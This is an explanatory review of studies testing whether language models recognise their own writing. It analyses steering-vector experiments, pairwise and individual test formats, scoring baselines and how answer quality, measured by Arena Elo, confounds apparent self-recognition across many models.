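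Adding the vector also changed open-ended answers. Llama had attributed a news passage about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the vector added it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" It also answered that it was Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla. Adding the vector at layer 16 did not change the answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question about people's names, so the effect was not just a general tendency to agree. Subtracting it had a modest effect on that task, perhaps because "not self" overlaps with negation in general.

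Zhou and colleagues point out that this kind of steering does not make a model better at recognition, because it pushes the answer in the same direction whoever wrote the text. To improve accuracy, they instead used the final layer's activity to classify each text as the model's own or someone else's, then pushed the model towards the corresponding answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 48.7% to 66.2%. The gain shows that the model's internal activity contained information about authorship that its answers did not reflect. It does not mean that Llama had learned to recognise itself, because the classifier made the decision.

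To find out whether Llama normally uses the self vector, v, Ackerman and Panickssery removed it at layer 16. They replaced each activation h with h − (h·v)v, which has no component in the direction of v. The share of texts that Llama claimed as its own fell from about 50% to under 30%. Removing the vector had no effect on unrelated tasks or on the base model's answers.

This is good evidence that the chat model relies on the vector to claim authorship. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises its own writing, since the fall in claims did not depend on who had written the text. The same fall would occur if the vector represented only the answer "I wrote this".

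Another experiment came closer to testing how the model reads a text. The researchers added the vector to the text's tokens and left the answer token alone, which they called "colouring". Llama became more likely to say it had written the coloured text, and less likely when they subtracted the vector. In the pairwise format, colouring could make Llama switch its choice, even though it answered with a number, not a claim of authorship. The vector can therefore affect how the model perceives a text as well as what it answers.

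Llama did not depend much on the vector to recognise its own writing, however. When the researchers removed the vector from the text tokens in the individual format, Llama became less confident in the right answer in 55.6% of SAD trials and 58.1% of Quora trials. If the removal had made no difference, both figures would be about 50%. The effects were even smaller in the pairwise format, and not statistically significant on SAD. The researchers had not expected a vector built from a few hundred short texts to capture everything about Llama's style.

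The base model's internal activity complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's claim that a model needs prior exposure to its own writing. On average, Llama's texts activated the layer-16 vector more than human texts did in both the base and chat models. But the activation correlated with the answers only in the chat model, and the correlations were weak, between 0.11 and 0.15 in magnitude. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that early layers register features of the text in both models, while the middle layers turn those features into a decision only in the chat model. If so, at least some of the information was there before post-training, which added the link between that information and the answer. This is closer to the rival view.

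It is also unclear how specific the vector is to Llama. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, while rude or technical ones had the opposite effect. When the researchers added very large multiples of the vector, Llama produced nonsense full of the word "good", and they noted that the idea of "good" seemed to be part of the vector. The vector may represent the approved style of an assistant as much as Llama's own identity.

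The vector also varied with the kind of writing. The researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare vectors built from different datasets. Vectors from the three summary datasets had similarities of 0.85 to 0.90 with each other, but only about 0.5 with the vector from SAD. So even within one small model, the "self" direction was only partly the same across tasks, and outside researchers cannot look for it in a closed model.

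### Claude Sonnet 3.5 as an outside reader

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to check whether Llama's texts contained clues that any capable reader could use. They showed it pairs of texts, told it that one was by a human and the other by an AI model, and asked which was the AI's, without saying that the model was Llama. Sonnet beat chance on all four datasets. Compared with Llama picking out its own text, Sonnet was more accurate on SAD, about as accurate on CNN and XSUM, and less accurate on DOLLY.

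These results weaken the case that Llama's pairwise scores came from knowledge of itself. On three datasets, another model did at least as well as Llama, so scoring that well did not require experience as Llama. Llama did better only on DOLLY, but there its published score in the individual format, where it judges a single text, was no better than chance.

Sonnet is an AI assistant too, so if assistants sound alike, it could have chosen the text that sounded more like its own. Its question was also easier, since it needed to know only what AI writing is like. The Llama base model did poorly even on this easier question, so success may require assistant training, greater capability or both. But success doesn't seem to require training on the model's own output, which was the central idea in the explanation of Llama's ability.

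Newer models are much better at this task. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the independent blogger n8programs tested whether models could tell AI-written text from human text without being shown any examples. GPT-4 scored 52%, while Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, scored 69% and 71%. By early 2026, the newest GPT and Claude models exceeded 90%. The sample contained only 100 examples, but the improvement is too large to be chance. This complicates using human comparison texts to test the prediction about scale, because a newer model could score higher on self-text recognition just by getting better at detecting AI writing.

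Claude wrote none of the texts in the outside-reader test, so the test is evidence about what Llama's scores mean, not about whether Claude recognises its own writing.

### Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge of its own text

Ackerman and Panickssery added the test of Sonnet on its own writing, and the prediction about larger models and other families, when they revised the October 2024 version of their paper. The revision appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

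They tested Sonnet in the individual format on DOLLY. They plotted its score in a figure but gave no number in the text, where they describe Sonnet's ability only as "superior" to that of Llama3-8b. That is a low standard on DOLLY, since Llama's 52.3% was not reliably different from guessing. If they used 400 pairs for Sonnet as well, a score of about 55% would have been reliably above chance, and about 59% would have been reliably above Llama's score. A comparison on SAD, where Llama scored 65.8%, would have been more demanding.

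Each model also judged its own texts, so the two were tested on different material. Sonnet may have done better because it is better at recognising itself, or because its DOLLY answers were easier to tell apart from the alternatives. The second explanation is plausible because Sonnet had more trouble than Llama identifying Llama's DOLLY answers in the outside-reader test. The researchers could have separated the explanations by asking each model to identify the other's answers as AI-written, or by asking a third model to identify both sets.

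Sonnet is a closed model, so the researchers could not repeat the comparisons that made the Llama results informative. It also differs from Llama3-8b in maker, training and general capability, so even a large advantage would not show which of these was responsible. The test gives reason to think that one Claude model could recognise its own short answers to some degree, but it cannot show that the ability grows with scale or works the same way in Claude as in Llama.

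## Two studies that found no general self-recognition

Ackerman and Panickssery focused on whether a model can tell its own writing from a person's. Two other studies tested whether models can tell their own writing from other models', and both concluded that in general they can't. *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, by Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, tested ten models in July 2024, and Bai and colleagues tested ten newer ones in October 2025. The 2024 study covered three Claude models, two GPT models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but Ackerman and Panickssery's paper, which came out three months later, doesn't cite it.

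### Picking one's own answer to a security question

Companies often confirm a customer's identity with a security question, such as the name of a first teacher. Davidson and colleagues had language models invent their own:

1. They asked each model for a prompt whose answer would help it determine whether another copy of itself or a different model had responded. Each model wrote 500, and the researchers removed duplicates and drew 300 from each.
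2. All ten models answered these questions without knowing their purpose, first at any length and then with limits of 100 and 250 words. The researchers threw out answers that named a model or its maker. This left 50 to 200 questions from each model that all ten had answered.
3. Each model then saw a question with two, three or five answers, one of them its own, and had to pick the one it had written. With two answers, the researchers showed both orders. Each model made more than 45,000 choices in all.

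One of GPT-3.5's questions was "Can you describe a vivid childhood memory that still brings you joy?" GPT-3.5 answered with a story about running through the sprinklers with siblings. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave almost the same story, but first stated that an AI assistant has no childhood memories. Neither model has a childhood to remember, so a model judging which answer is its own has to predict how it would usually handle such a question.

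The first column of figures below gives the share of two-answer trials in which each model chose its own answer over a rival's, with no limit on answer length. This share is averaged over the results that Davidson and colleagues published for the model's nine rivals. The second column averages that share with how often those rivals chose their own answers over the model's.

| Model | Chose its own answer | Averaged with its rivals' choices |
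|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 65% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 58% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 55% | 51% |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | 52% | 52% |
| Mixtral-8x22B (Mistral) | 50% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Google) | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31% | 52% |

Six of the ten models scored above 50% on the first measure. Davidson and colleagues did not think this showed that some models recognise themselves and others don't, because GPT-3.5 was wrong far too often to be guessing. It consistently chose other models' answers over its own, and the other models agreed with its choices.

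The second column shows why this matters. Suppose two models can't tell which of them wrote each answer, but agree about which answer is better. Whenever one picks its own answer, the other picks that same answer instead of its own. The rates at which they choose their own answers therefore add up to 100% and average 50%, even if one rate is much higher than the other. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's 30% of the time, which averages 59%. Across all the pairs, the average is 52%.

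So the weakest models' failures offset almost all of the best models' apparent success. Even the remaining two points may not reflect recognition, because two models can each prefer their own style without recognising it as their own. Position bias can also produce a surplus by pulling GPT-3.5's low score up towards 50%.

### Why the models seem to choose the best answer

Davidson and colleagues found further evidence that the models were judging quality. When they asked a model which answer it preferred, instead of which one it had written, the overall pattern of choices stayed much the same. They also had models compare answers to different, unrelated questions. A model that could recognise its own style should still have identified its own answer, but many models' scores moved towards 50%.

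Models ranked each other's answers in an order similar to public leaderboards such as MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. Most of the other judges favoured their own answers over GPT-4's, and GPT-4 often favoured theirs. "Best" therefore has to mean whatever these models like in an answer, which need not match the capability scores of the model that wrote it. Davidson and colleagues had no independent measure of answer quality and described this part of their explanation as conjecture. St. Amand and colleagues later measured the quality heuristic directly, across several test formats.

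They suggested that the habit comes from post-training. RLHF teaches a model to produce answers that people would rate highly, so a model might treat any highly rated answer as one it could have written. Different companies' models would agree about quality because large groups of human raters tend to agree. This fits Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that the "self" vector in Llama3-8b-Instruct seemed to include the idea of "good".

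Some models did identify their own answers more than 90% of the time on particular questions, and Davidson and colleagues thought that a series of such questions might let a model recognise itself reliably. But the questions that worked differed from model to model. At most five of the ten models scored above 70% on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

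High scores often coincided with opening remarks ("What a great question!"), refusals or unusual formatting. With answers of up to 100 words, Llama 3 70B chose its own answer 67% of the time when that answer had neither an opening remark nor a refusal, 80% when it had an opening remark and 88% when it had a refusal. The figures for Claude 3 Opus were 62%, 82% and 75%. Davidson and colleagues treated these features as giveaways, but habitually opening with praise or a disclaimer is part of a model's style. A model that chooses its answer because it knows it writes this way has recognised itself, if crudely. The data don't show whether the models did this or preferred such openings in general.

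### One text at a time

Bai and colleagues set out to resolve the disagreement between Davidson and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and four Chinese models: DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Each model responded to 20 prompts on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. It wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, which gave two collections of 1,000 texts across the ten models.

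In the first test, they showed a model one text and asked, "Did you generate this text?" They did not include the original prompt or tell the model how many of the texts were its own. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the shorter texts, with individual models ranging from 47.9% to 90.0%. On the longer texts, the average was 72.3%, with individual models ranging from 11.4% to 90.0%.

The models failed in opposite ways. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said they had written a text. GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts, and Claude Sonnet 4 also claimed many that it hadn't written. Gemini's answers changed with text length, and it was the only model that mostly answered "yes" on the 500-word texts.

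Bai and colleagues found the lower accuracy on longer texts surprising, because longer texts should contain more clues to authorship. Much of the drop came from Gemini, which claimed a larger share of the longer texts as its own. The 11.4% must be Gemini's score, since only a model that claims nearly every text could score so low. Gemini scored somewhere between 47.9% and 90.0% on the shorter texts, so it alone accounts for between 37% and 80% of the drop in the average. A model that claims more texts loses accuracy on this test even if it can tell its own texts from others just as well as before.

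### Why 90% is the wrong standard

Bai and colleagues compared these scores with a baseline of 90%. Each model had written 100 of the 1,000 texts in a collection, so one text in ten was its own. A model that always answered "no" would be wrong about those 100 and right about the other 900:

accuracy = (0 + 900) / 1,000 = 90%.

A model that never claimed a text as its own would score 90% without recognising anything. Most models scored below 90%, which Bai and colleagues took as evidence of failure. But a score below 90% only means that a model made more false claims than correct ones, and it can do that while still claiming a larger share of its own texts than of others'.

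They therefore also reported F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed texts that are the model's own) and recall (the share of its own texts that the model claims). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All ten models scored below 30%. F1 is also low when so few of the texts are the model's own, so these scores are not decisive. The table compares F1 with the balanced score, on which guessing gets 50%, in four invented cases.

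| How the model answers | Own texts claimed, of 100 | Others' texts claimed, of 900 | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Rarely "yes" | 20 | 20 | 90% | 29% | 59% |
| "Yes" to a third | 60 | 270 | 69% | 28% | 65% |

The model in the last row claims its own texts at twice the rate it claims other models' texts, but it would look like a failure by either measure, because its accuracy is far below the baseline and its F1 is below 30%. A model that cannot recognise its own texts has an expected F1 of at most 18%, which it reaches by claiming every text. Bai and colleagues attributed F1 scores above 10% to overclaiming, but a score clearly above 18%, even one below 30%, would require some ability to tell the texts apart.

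The balanced score does confirm some of the failures. Gemini was right about 114 of the 1,000 longer texts. Even if those included all 100 of its own, it correctly rejected only 14 of the other 900, so its balanced score was at most (100% + 1.6%) / 2, or about 51%. The models that almost always answered "no" must also have scored close to 50%.

For those models, though, a run of "no" answers doesn't prove that they had no information. A model that starts from a one-in-ten chance that a text is its own should answer "yes" only if it was at least nine times as likely as another model to write that text, so weak evidence would never be enough. GPT-5 showed similar caution in one case, leaning towards "no" in its written reasoning because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". In the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4's token probabilities revealed some recognition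 that its answers would have hidden, but Bai and colleagues scored only the answers.

### Crediting GPT and Claude

The second test avoids the baseline problem. Bai and colleagues showed each model a text and a list of all ten models, and asked which one had written it. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Average accuracy was 10.3% on one collection and 10.9% on the other, though the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which collection. They found that neither figure differed significantly from chance, and even a real advantage of less than one percentage point would have little practical use.

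The models' guesses were far from random, however. On the shorter texts, 94.0% of them named a GPT or Claude model, rising to 97.7% on the longer ones. The three GPT models and one Claude model had written only 40% of the texts. A judge that chose at random among those four would be right a quarter of the time on their texts and never on the rest:

0.40 × 0.25 = 10%.

The bias therefore leads to the same score as guessing. It also prevents most models from recognising their own texts, because a DeepSeek model that always names GPT or Claude can never identify what it wrote itself. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves on the shorter texts, and four on the longer ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, while Claude Sonnet 4 claimed more of the longer texts than it had written.

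Bai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM. These models often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as the top tier and associated good writing with them. GLM and Claude suggested that Chinese models might write differently. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the construction "not merely X but Y". Gemini had actually written the text, and it used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study.

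This looks like the quality heuristic again. In the security-question test, a model following that heuristic had to label the answer it preferred as its own, but when given a list of model names, it can attribute the answer to whichever model it associates with good writing.

A model could recognise its own writing and still choose the wrong label, because naming an author also requires knowledge unrelated to style. GPT-5 once rejected the option "gpt-5" on the grounds that no such model had been released. When asked who they were, nine of the models always named the right family, but GLM called itself Claude half the time. Bai and colleagues replied that knowing its family should be enough for a model to choose correctly, except for the three GPT models, and that models did no better in a small preliminary experiment with family names.

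### Larger and newer models

At first sight, the security-question results support the prediction about scale. The more capable model chose its own answer more often in every family that had more than one:

- Claude 3 went from 55% for Haiku to 58% for Sonnet and 65% for Opus.
- Llama 3 went from 55% with 8 billion parameters to 65% with 70 billion.
- GPT went from 31% for GPT-3.5 to 43% for GPT-4.

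A model that writes better answers would get the same advantage simply by choosing the best one. Averaging in the rivals' choices removes most of this advantage, shrinking Llama's ten-point gap to about one point and Opus's lead over Haiku to about three. These averages also reflect the rivals' abilities, so they could hide part of a real difference.

Position bias is another flaw in the Llama comparison. Llama 3 8B chose the first of two answers in 90% of trials. Its own answer came first half the time, so it could not have scored above 60%, however well it could recognise its own writing. Some of the gap may therefore come from the larger model being less influenced by answer order.

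Bai and colleagues reported no trend with size, but they did not design their study to find one, and it included only one model from most companies. Newer models did not stand out either. GPT-5 almost never claimed its own texts, while the older GPT-4.1 named itself every time. All the models Bai and colleagues tested were newer than those in the 2024 study, but the two studies used tests too different for their scores to be compared. Neither study provides good evidence that recognition improves with size or in newer models.

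### Whether the tests were too hard

One objection to both studies is that they used difficult formats and compared models' text only with text from other models. Llama3-8b-Instruct also mostly failed to tell its own text from other chatbots' once length was equal, which Ackerman and Panickssery attribute to similar post-training. On this view, the negative results in both studies are expected and don't contradict models' success at telling their own writing from human writing.

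The complaint about format applies mainly to Bai and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues' two-answer test was the easier, pairwise kind, and they checked whether adding answers made models worse at the task. They assumed a judge scores each answer and picks the one with the highest score, with scores drawn from a normal curve centred on X for its own answer and on 0 for the others. With two answers, accuracy is then Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given value. An accuracy of 65% means X is about 0.54, which predicts about 35% accuracy with five answers, where guessing would give 20%.

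For many models, the results with three and five answers closely matched this prediction. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better than predicted, while GPT-4 and Mixtral did worse. The number of options therefore doesn't explain the overall result.

In one condition, Bai and colleagues told the models that one of ten listed systems had written the text. This made little difference, although GPT-4.1's F1 improved somewhat, so confusion about the possible authors was probably not the main problem. But the list still implied that each model had written only one text in ten, which encourages models to answer "no". St. Amand and colleagues used a 50/50 split, and many models did somewhat better than chance, even against equally capable rivals.

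Both groups have a good reason to compare models only with models. Davidson and colleagues imagine two copies of one AI lawyer representing opposite sides of a case. If one copy recognised the other, it could use its knowledge of itself to predict the other's moves or work out what the other client had told its lawyer. It would need to know that its opponent was a copy of itself and not another company's model, which it couldn't learn by telling AI writing from human writing.

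The 2024 study is strong evidence against a general ability in the models it tested, because it used the easier format and still found only a small surplus once shared preferences were removed. Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no test is weaker evidence, since it could miss a modest ability. They also acknowledged that makers of commercial models may have trained them not to recognise themselves, to avoid any appearance of self-consciousness. Researchers who see only a closed model's answers can't easily distinguish such training from a lack of ability.

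## Twenty-one models from seven developers compared

Earlier studies of self-text recognition used different models, texts and questions, so it was hard to tell which of these caused their conflicting results. In August 2026, St. Amand and colleagues gave 21 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot the same set of tests. More capable models recognised their own text more often, as Ackerman and Panickssery had predicted. But models also tended to claim whichever answer seemed better as their own, and accounting for this removes most of the stronger models' advantage.

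### The texts and the tests

Each model answered 250 requests from four public collections:

- **WikiSum** (50 requests) asks for a long, detailed one-paragraph summary of a how-to article.
- **ShareGPT** (100) contains ordinary requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as correcting some sentences or planning a translation app.
- **PKU-SafeRLHF** (50) contains questions that touch on harm, such as how to fake a bank statement to get a loan. The instructions discouraged brief refusals.
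- **BigCodeBench** (50) contains programming problems.

The models then judged their own answers against other models' answers to the same requests. Three can work with or without writing out their reasoning first, and St. Amand and colleagues tested them both ways, which made 24 judges.

Every judge did the pairwise and individual tests with the texts in the user's message. Thirteen also did both tests with the texts in assistant turns, as though the judge had just written them. In the pairwise test with assistant turns, the conversation contained the same request twice, with a different answer each time. The last message told the judge that another model's text had replaced one of its answers and asked which answer was still its own.

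Each judge saw every pair in both orders. In the individual format it saw every text twice, with the answers "1" and "2" swapping meanings, so that a habit of answering "1" could not affect the score. The individual format used the balanced score, which can also be written as

score = 0.5 + (share of own texts claimed − share of others' texts claimed) / 2.

A score of 60% therefore means that a model labels its own texts as its own 20 percentage points more often than it does other models' texts. Individual scores look small partly because they exceed 50% by only half of this difference.

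### Raw scores

In the pairwise format, with the texts in the user's message, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more on all four tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.0 80B was also well above chance on all four and reached about 95% on the summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance on several tasks. Accuracy correlated positively with Arena Elo, at between 0.58 and 0.80 depending on the task.

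Most models scored much closer to 50% when they saw one text at a time than when they saw two, and the correlations with Arena Elo ranged from 0.29 to 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B fell from third to twelfth. Claude Opus 4.1 still did well on three of the four tasks, but its score on code dropped sharply. GPT-4.1 did well on all four, and on the ShareGPT requests it did better than it had with pairs.

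Both formats used the same texts, so these changes must come from how the models were shown the texts and judged them. A second text for comparison explains the higher pairwise scores, but not the ones below chance. To score below chance, a model must be following a cue that points to the wrong text.

### What an Arena score measures

Quality is the main suspected explanation, and St. Amand and colleagues measured it with Arena Elo. On Arena's website, a visitor enters a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one, calls it a tie or rejects both before seeing the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that these votes agree well with expert raters' judgments.

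Arena turns the votes into scores with a statistical method for paired comparisons. Only the difference between two scores matters. If model A's score is d points higher than model B's, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which scored 1,224, and a version of GPT-4, which scored 1,314. With this 90-point difference, voters are expected to prefer GPT-4 about 63% of the time. The expected rate is 64% for a difference of 100 points and 80% for 236 points, the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 4.1.

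Small differences in score mean little. Sonnet 4.5 scores six points higher than Opus 4.1 in the study, which would give it 51% of the votes between the two. When LMArena, as the site was then called, changed its ranking method, it listed Sonnet 4.5, the reasoning version of Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among four models, any of which could have ranked first.

St. Amand and colleagues took all their scores from March 2026, although the models came out at different times. That would be a problem if voters' preferences between the same two models changed over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, checked this with 1.26 million votes between unchanged models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed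 the same. Differences in score therefore seem fairly stable.

Arena Elo is a poor substitute for size, however. Qwen 3.0 80B scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B, 1,402 against 1,346, although it has 80 billion parameters and Llama has 405 billion. Llama also uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen uses only 3 billion, according to its Alibaba developers. Developers can also train a model to write the way voters like, although Arena's *FAQ* describes an adjustment for style. A correlation between recognition and Arena Elo is therefore evidence that models people prefer get higher recognition scores, whatever their size.

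### The quality heuristic

Davidson and colleagues could offer the quality heuristic only as a conjecture. St. Amand and colleagues tested it in two ways.

They first compared accuracy with score distance, which is the judge's Arena Elo minus that of the model that wrote the other text. If judges pick the better text as their own, they should do well against weaker models and badly against stronger ones. This pattern appeared in both formats and both parts of the conversation. Judges were right almost every time against much weaker models and less often than chance against much stronger ones.

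Score distance accounted for 23 to 34% of the variation in a judge's accuracy within a task. The rest is not necessarily due to recognition. A fair amount must be noise, because three of the tasks used only 50 requests for each pair of models. Arena Elo also gives each model a single overall score, so it misses cases where one model is better than another at code but worse at summaries.

For the second test, they asked 18 of the judges which text was better, using a prompt almost identical to the authorship prompt. When the models compared pairs of texts, the two questions produced very similar results. How often a model chose its own text as the better one accounted for 61 to 89% of the variation in how often it claimed to have written it, depending on the task. When the models judged texts one at a time, the figure ranged from 4 to 75%. Individual scores vary less, which would weaken the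 relationship even if the models were judging in the same way.

The similarity could also arise because models recognise their own text and rate it higher for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4's rating of a summary changes with the author named on the label. But this would not explain why weaker models regularly chose a stronger rival's text over their own, whereas the quality heuristic explains both the successes and the failures.

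The heuristic also makes the raw correlations misleading. Every judge faced roughly the same set of rivals, so stronger judges faced more models weaker than themselves. Claiming the better text would therefore make accuracy rise with Arena Elo even if no model could recognise its own writing.

### Accuracy against an equally rated model

To separate recognition from this effect, St. Amand and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

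accuracy = slope × score distance + intercept.

All judges share one slope, but each has its own intercept for each task, and averaging these gives one intercept per judge. The slope therefore depends on how the same judge does against different rivals, and differences in ability between judges don't affect it. The intercept is the accuracy the line predicts against a model with the same Arena Elo, where the score distance is zero. A judge that relied only on quality should have an intercept of about 0.5, since neither model's text would usually be better. A higher intercept means something other than quality is helping it.

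For pairs in the user's message, the slope was 0.15 per 100 points. Llama 3.1 8B has an Arena Elo of 1,211 and an intercept of 0.643, and Claude Opus 4.1 has an Arena Elo of 1,447 and an intercept of 0.722. When Llama has to pick its own text over one by Opus, the score distance is 1,211 − 1,447 = −236, and the line predicts

0.643 + 0.15 × (−2.36) = 0.289.

Llama should therefore be right only about 29% of the time, although its intercept is well above chance. When Opus is the judge, the distance is +236 and the prediction is

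0.722 + 0.15 × 2.36 = 1.076.

The straight line gives an impossible accuracy of 108% because it keeps rising, while real accuracy has to level off as it approaches 100%. A curve of the same shape as Arena's formula, with the same two intercepts, would give about 91% for Opus and 32% for Llama. The line is a reasonable summary for models of similar strength but unreliable for models far apart.

The two predictions average 0.683, the same as the two intercepts, because the effect of quality cancels out. The same kind of averaging gave about 52% for Davidson and colleagues' models on the security questions, while the average intercept here was about 60%. This study used newer models and different texts, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

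The slope is also close to what the quality heuristic alone would produce. Under Arena's formula, a model rated 100 points higher than another gets 64% of the votes, 14 percentage points above an even split. A judge that always claimed the answer a typical voter preferred would therefore gain about 0.14 in accuracy per 100 points, and the fitted slope was 0.15. The judges may still have relied on quality only some of the time, which would be enough to produce this slope if they agree with each other about quality more consistently than voters do.

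The slopes and average intercepts for all four tests were as follows.

| Format | Position of the texts | Slope per 100 points | Average intercept | Judges with intercept above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | User's message | 0.15 | 0.599 | 21 of 23 |
| Pairwise | Assistant turns | 0.09 | 0.598 | 12 of 12 |
| Individual | User's message | 0.06 | 0.540 | 19 of 23 |
| Individual | Assistant turns | 0.05 | 0.516 | 8 of 12 |

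One judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, is missing from these results because it has no Arena score.

The individual slopes are much smaller than the pairwise ones, and the balanced score accounts for about half of the difference. Half of that score comes from the judge's answers about its own texts, which stay the same whoever the rival is, so only the other half can change with the rival's strength. Doubling the individual slopes to allow for this gives 0.12 and 0.10, close to the pairwise 0.15 and 0.09. The heuristic therefore seems to work in much the same way when a model sees only one text.

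Moving the texts into assistant turns raised the pairwise intercept of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.542 to 0.691 and that of Opus 4.1 from 0.722 to 0.792, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.643 to 0.568. In the individual format, every intercept for assistant turns was within 0.05 of chance. The pairwise scores suggest that at least two Claude models are better at spotting a text they didn't write when the texts are presented as their own earlier answers.

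### Whether the remaining ability grows with capability

If more capable models were better at recognition itself, not just at writing good answers, their intercepts should be higher. The published intercepts for the 23 judges show almost no such pattern. When the texts are in the user's message, the intercepts' correlation with Arena Elo is about 0.13 for pairs and −0.10 for single texts. With so few judges, the true pairwise correlation could plausibly be between about −0.3 and 0.5. A moderate relationship is therefore possible, but one close to the raw correlations of 0.58 to 0.80 is unlikely.

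Most of the raw difference between the two models in the worked example comes from the strength of their rivals. Llama 3.1 8B's rivals were on average about 175 points stronger than it was, while Opus 4.1's were about 70 points weaker. The line therefore implies average pairwise accuracies of roughly 38% for Llama and 83% for Opus. The strength of the rivals accounts for 37 percentage points of that gap, and the intercepts account for the other 8.

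St. Amand and colleagues also checked the correlations without a fitted line. They kept only pairs of models within 20 points of each other, where voters would prefer the stronger model at most 53% of the time.

| Task | Pairwise, all rivals | Pairwise, within 20 points | Individual, all rivals | Individual, within 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSum | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.47 |
| ShareGPT | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
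| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The pairwise correlations are close to zero, which agrees with the result from the intercepts. Some are positive and others negative, and few pairs of models were close enough to include. Many of those pairs came from a single developer, whose models may write alike. St. Amand and colleagues therefore treat this check as preliminary.

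A looser check removed only the rivals that were more than 20 points weaker than the judge. The pairwise correlations then ranged from 0.11 to 0.46. This is poor evidence that self-recognition improves with capability, because the weakest judges still faced much stronger rivals while the strongest judges faced near equals. The quality heuristic would also produce a positive correlation under those conditions.

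### Comparisons within model families

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training that complicate comparisons between companies. The table gives intercepts for texts in the user's message, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because the calculation does not account for all the judges facing the same rivals.

| Model | Arena Elo | Pairwise intercept | Individual intercept |
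|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,211 | 0.643 (0.61 to 0.68) | 0.554 (0.54 to 0.57) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,293 | 0.620 (0.60 to 0.64) | 0.525 (0.51 to 0.55) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,346 | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.55) | 0.567 (0.54 to 0.59) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1,336 | 0.482 (0.45 to 0.52) | 0.528 (0.51 to 0.54) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1,386 | 0.547 (0.50 to 0.60) | 0.552 (0.53 to 0.58) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,453 | 0.542 (0.51 to 0.57) | 0.526 (0.51 to 0.54) |
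| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,447 | 0.722 (0.70 to 0.75) | 0.615 (0.59 to 0.64) |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,317 | 0.578 (0.56 to 0.60) | 0.580 (0.56 to 0.60) |
| GPT-4o | 1,345 | 0.561 (0.54 to 0.58) | 0.543 (0.53 to 0.55) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,382 | 0.519 (0.48 to 0.56) | 0.517 (0.51 to 0.52) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,413 | 0.530 (0.51 to 0.55) | 0.601 (0.59 to 0.62) |

Llama provides the cleanest test of size. Meta has published the parameter counts, and according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it post-trained the models with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the trainers keep the best. Contrary to the prediction, the pairwise intercept falls as the models get larger, and the 405-billion-parameter model is barely above chance.

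The intercept for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, is less certain than its interval suggests. Every rival with an Arena score was stronger, and the closest, Llama 3.1 70B, was 82 points above it. The researchers never compared the 8B model with an equally strong one, so its intercept is extrapolated and depends on the slope. If this model's true slope were 0.12 instead of 0.15, its intercept would be about 0.59. That would weaken the downward trend without reversing it, because the 405B model's rivals were on average close to it in strength and its intercept would hardly change.

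Even without any correction for quality, the 405B Llama does no better than the 70B one, which has about a sixth as many parameters. The line implies average pairwise accuracies of roughly 38% for the 8B model, 49% for the 70B and 47% for the 405B.

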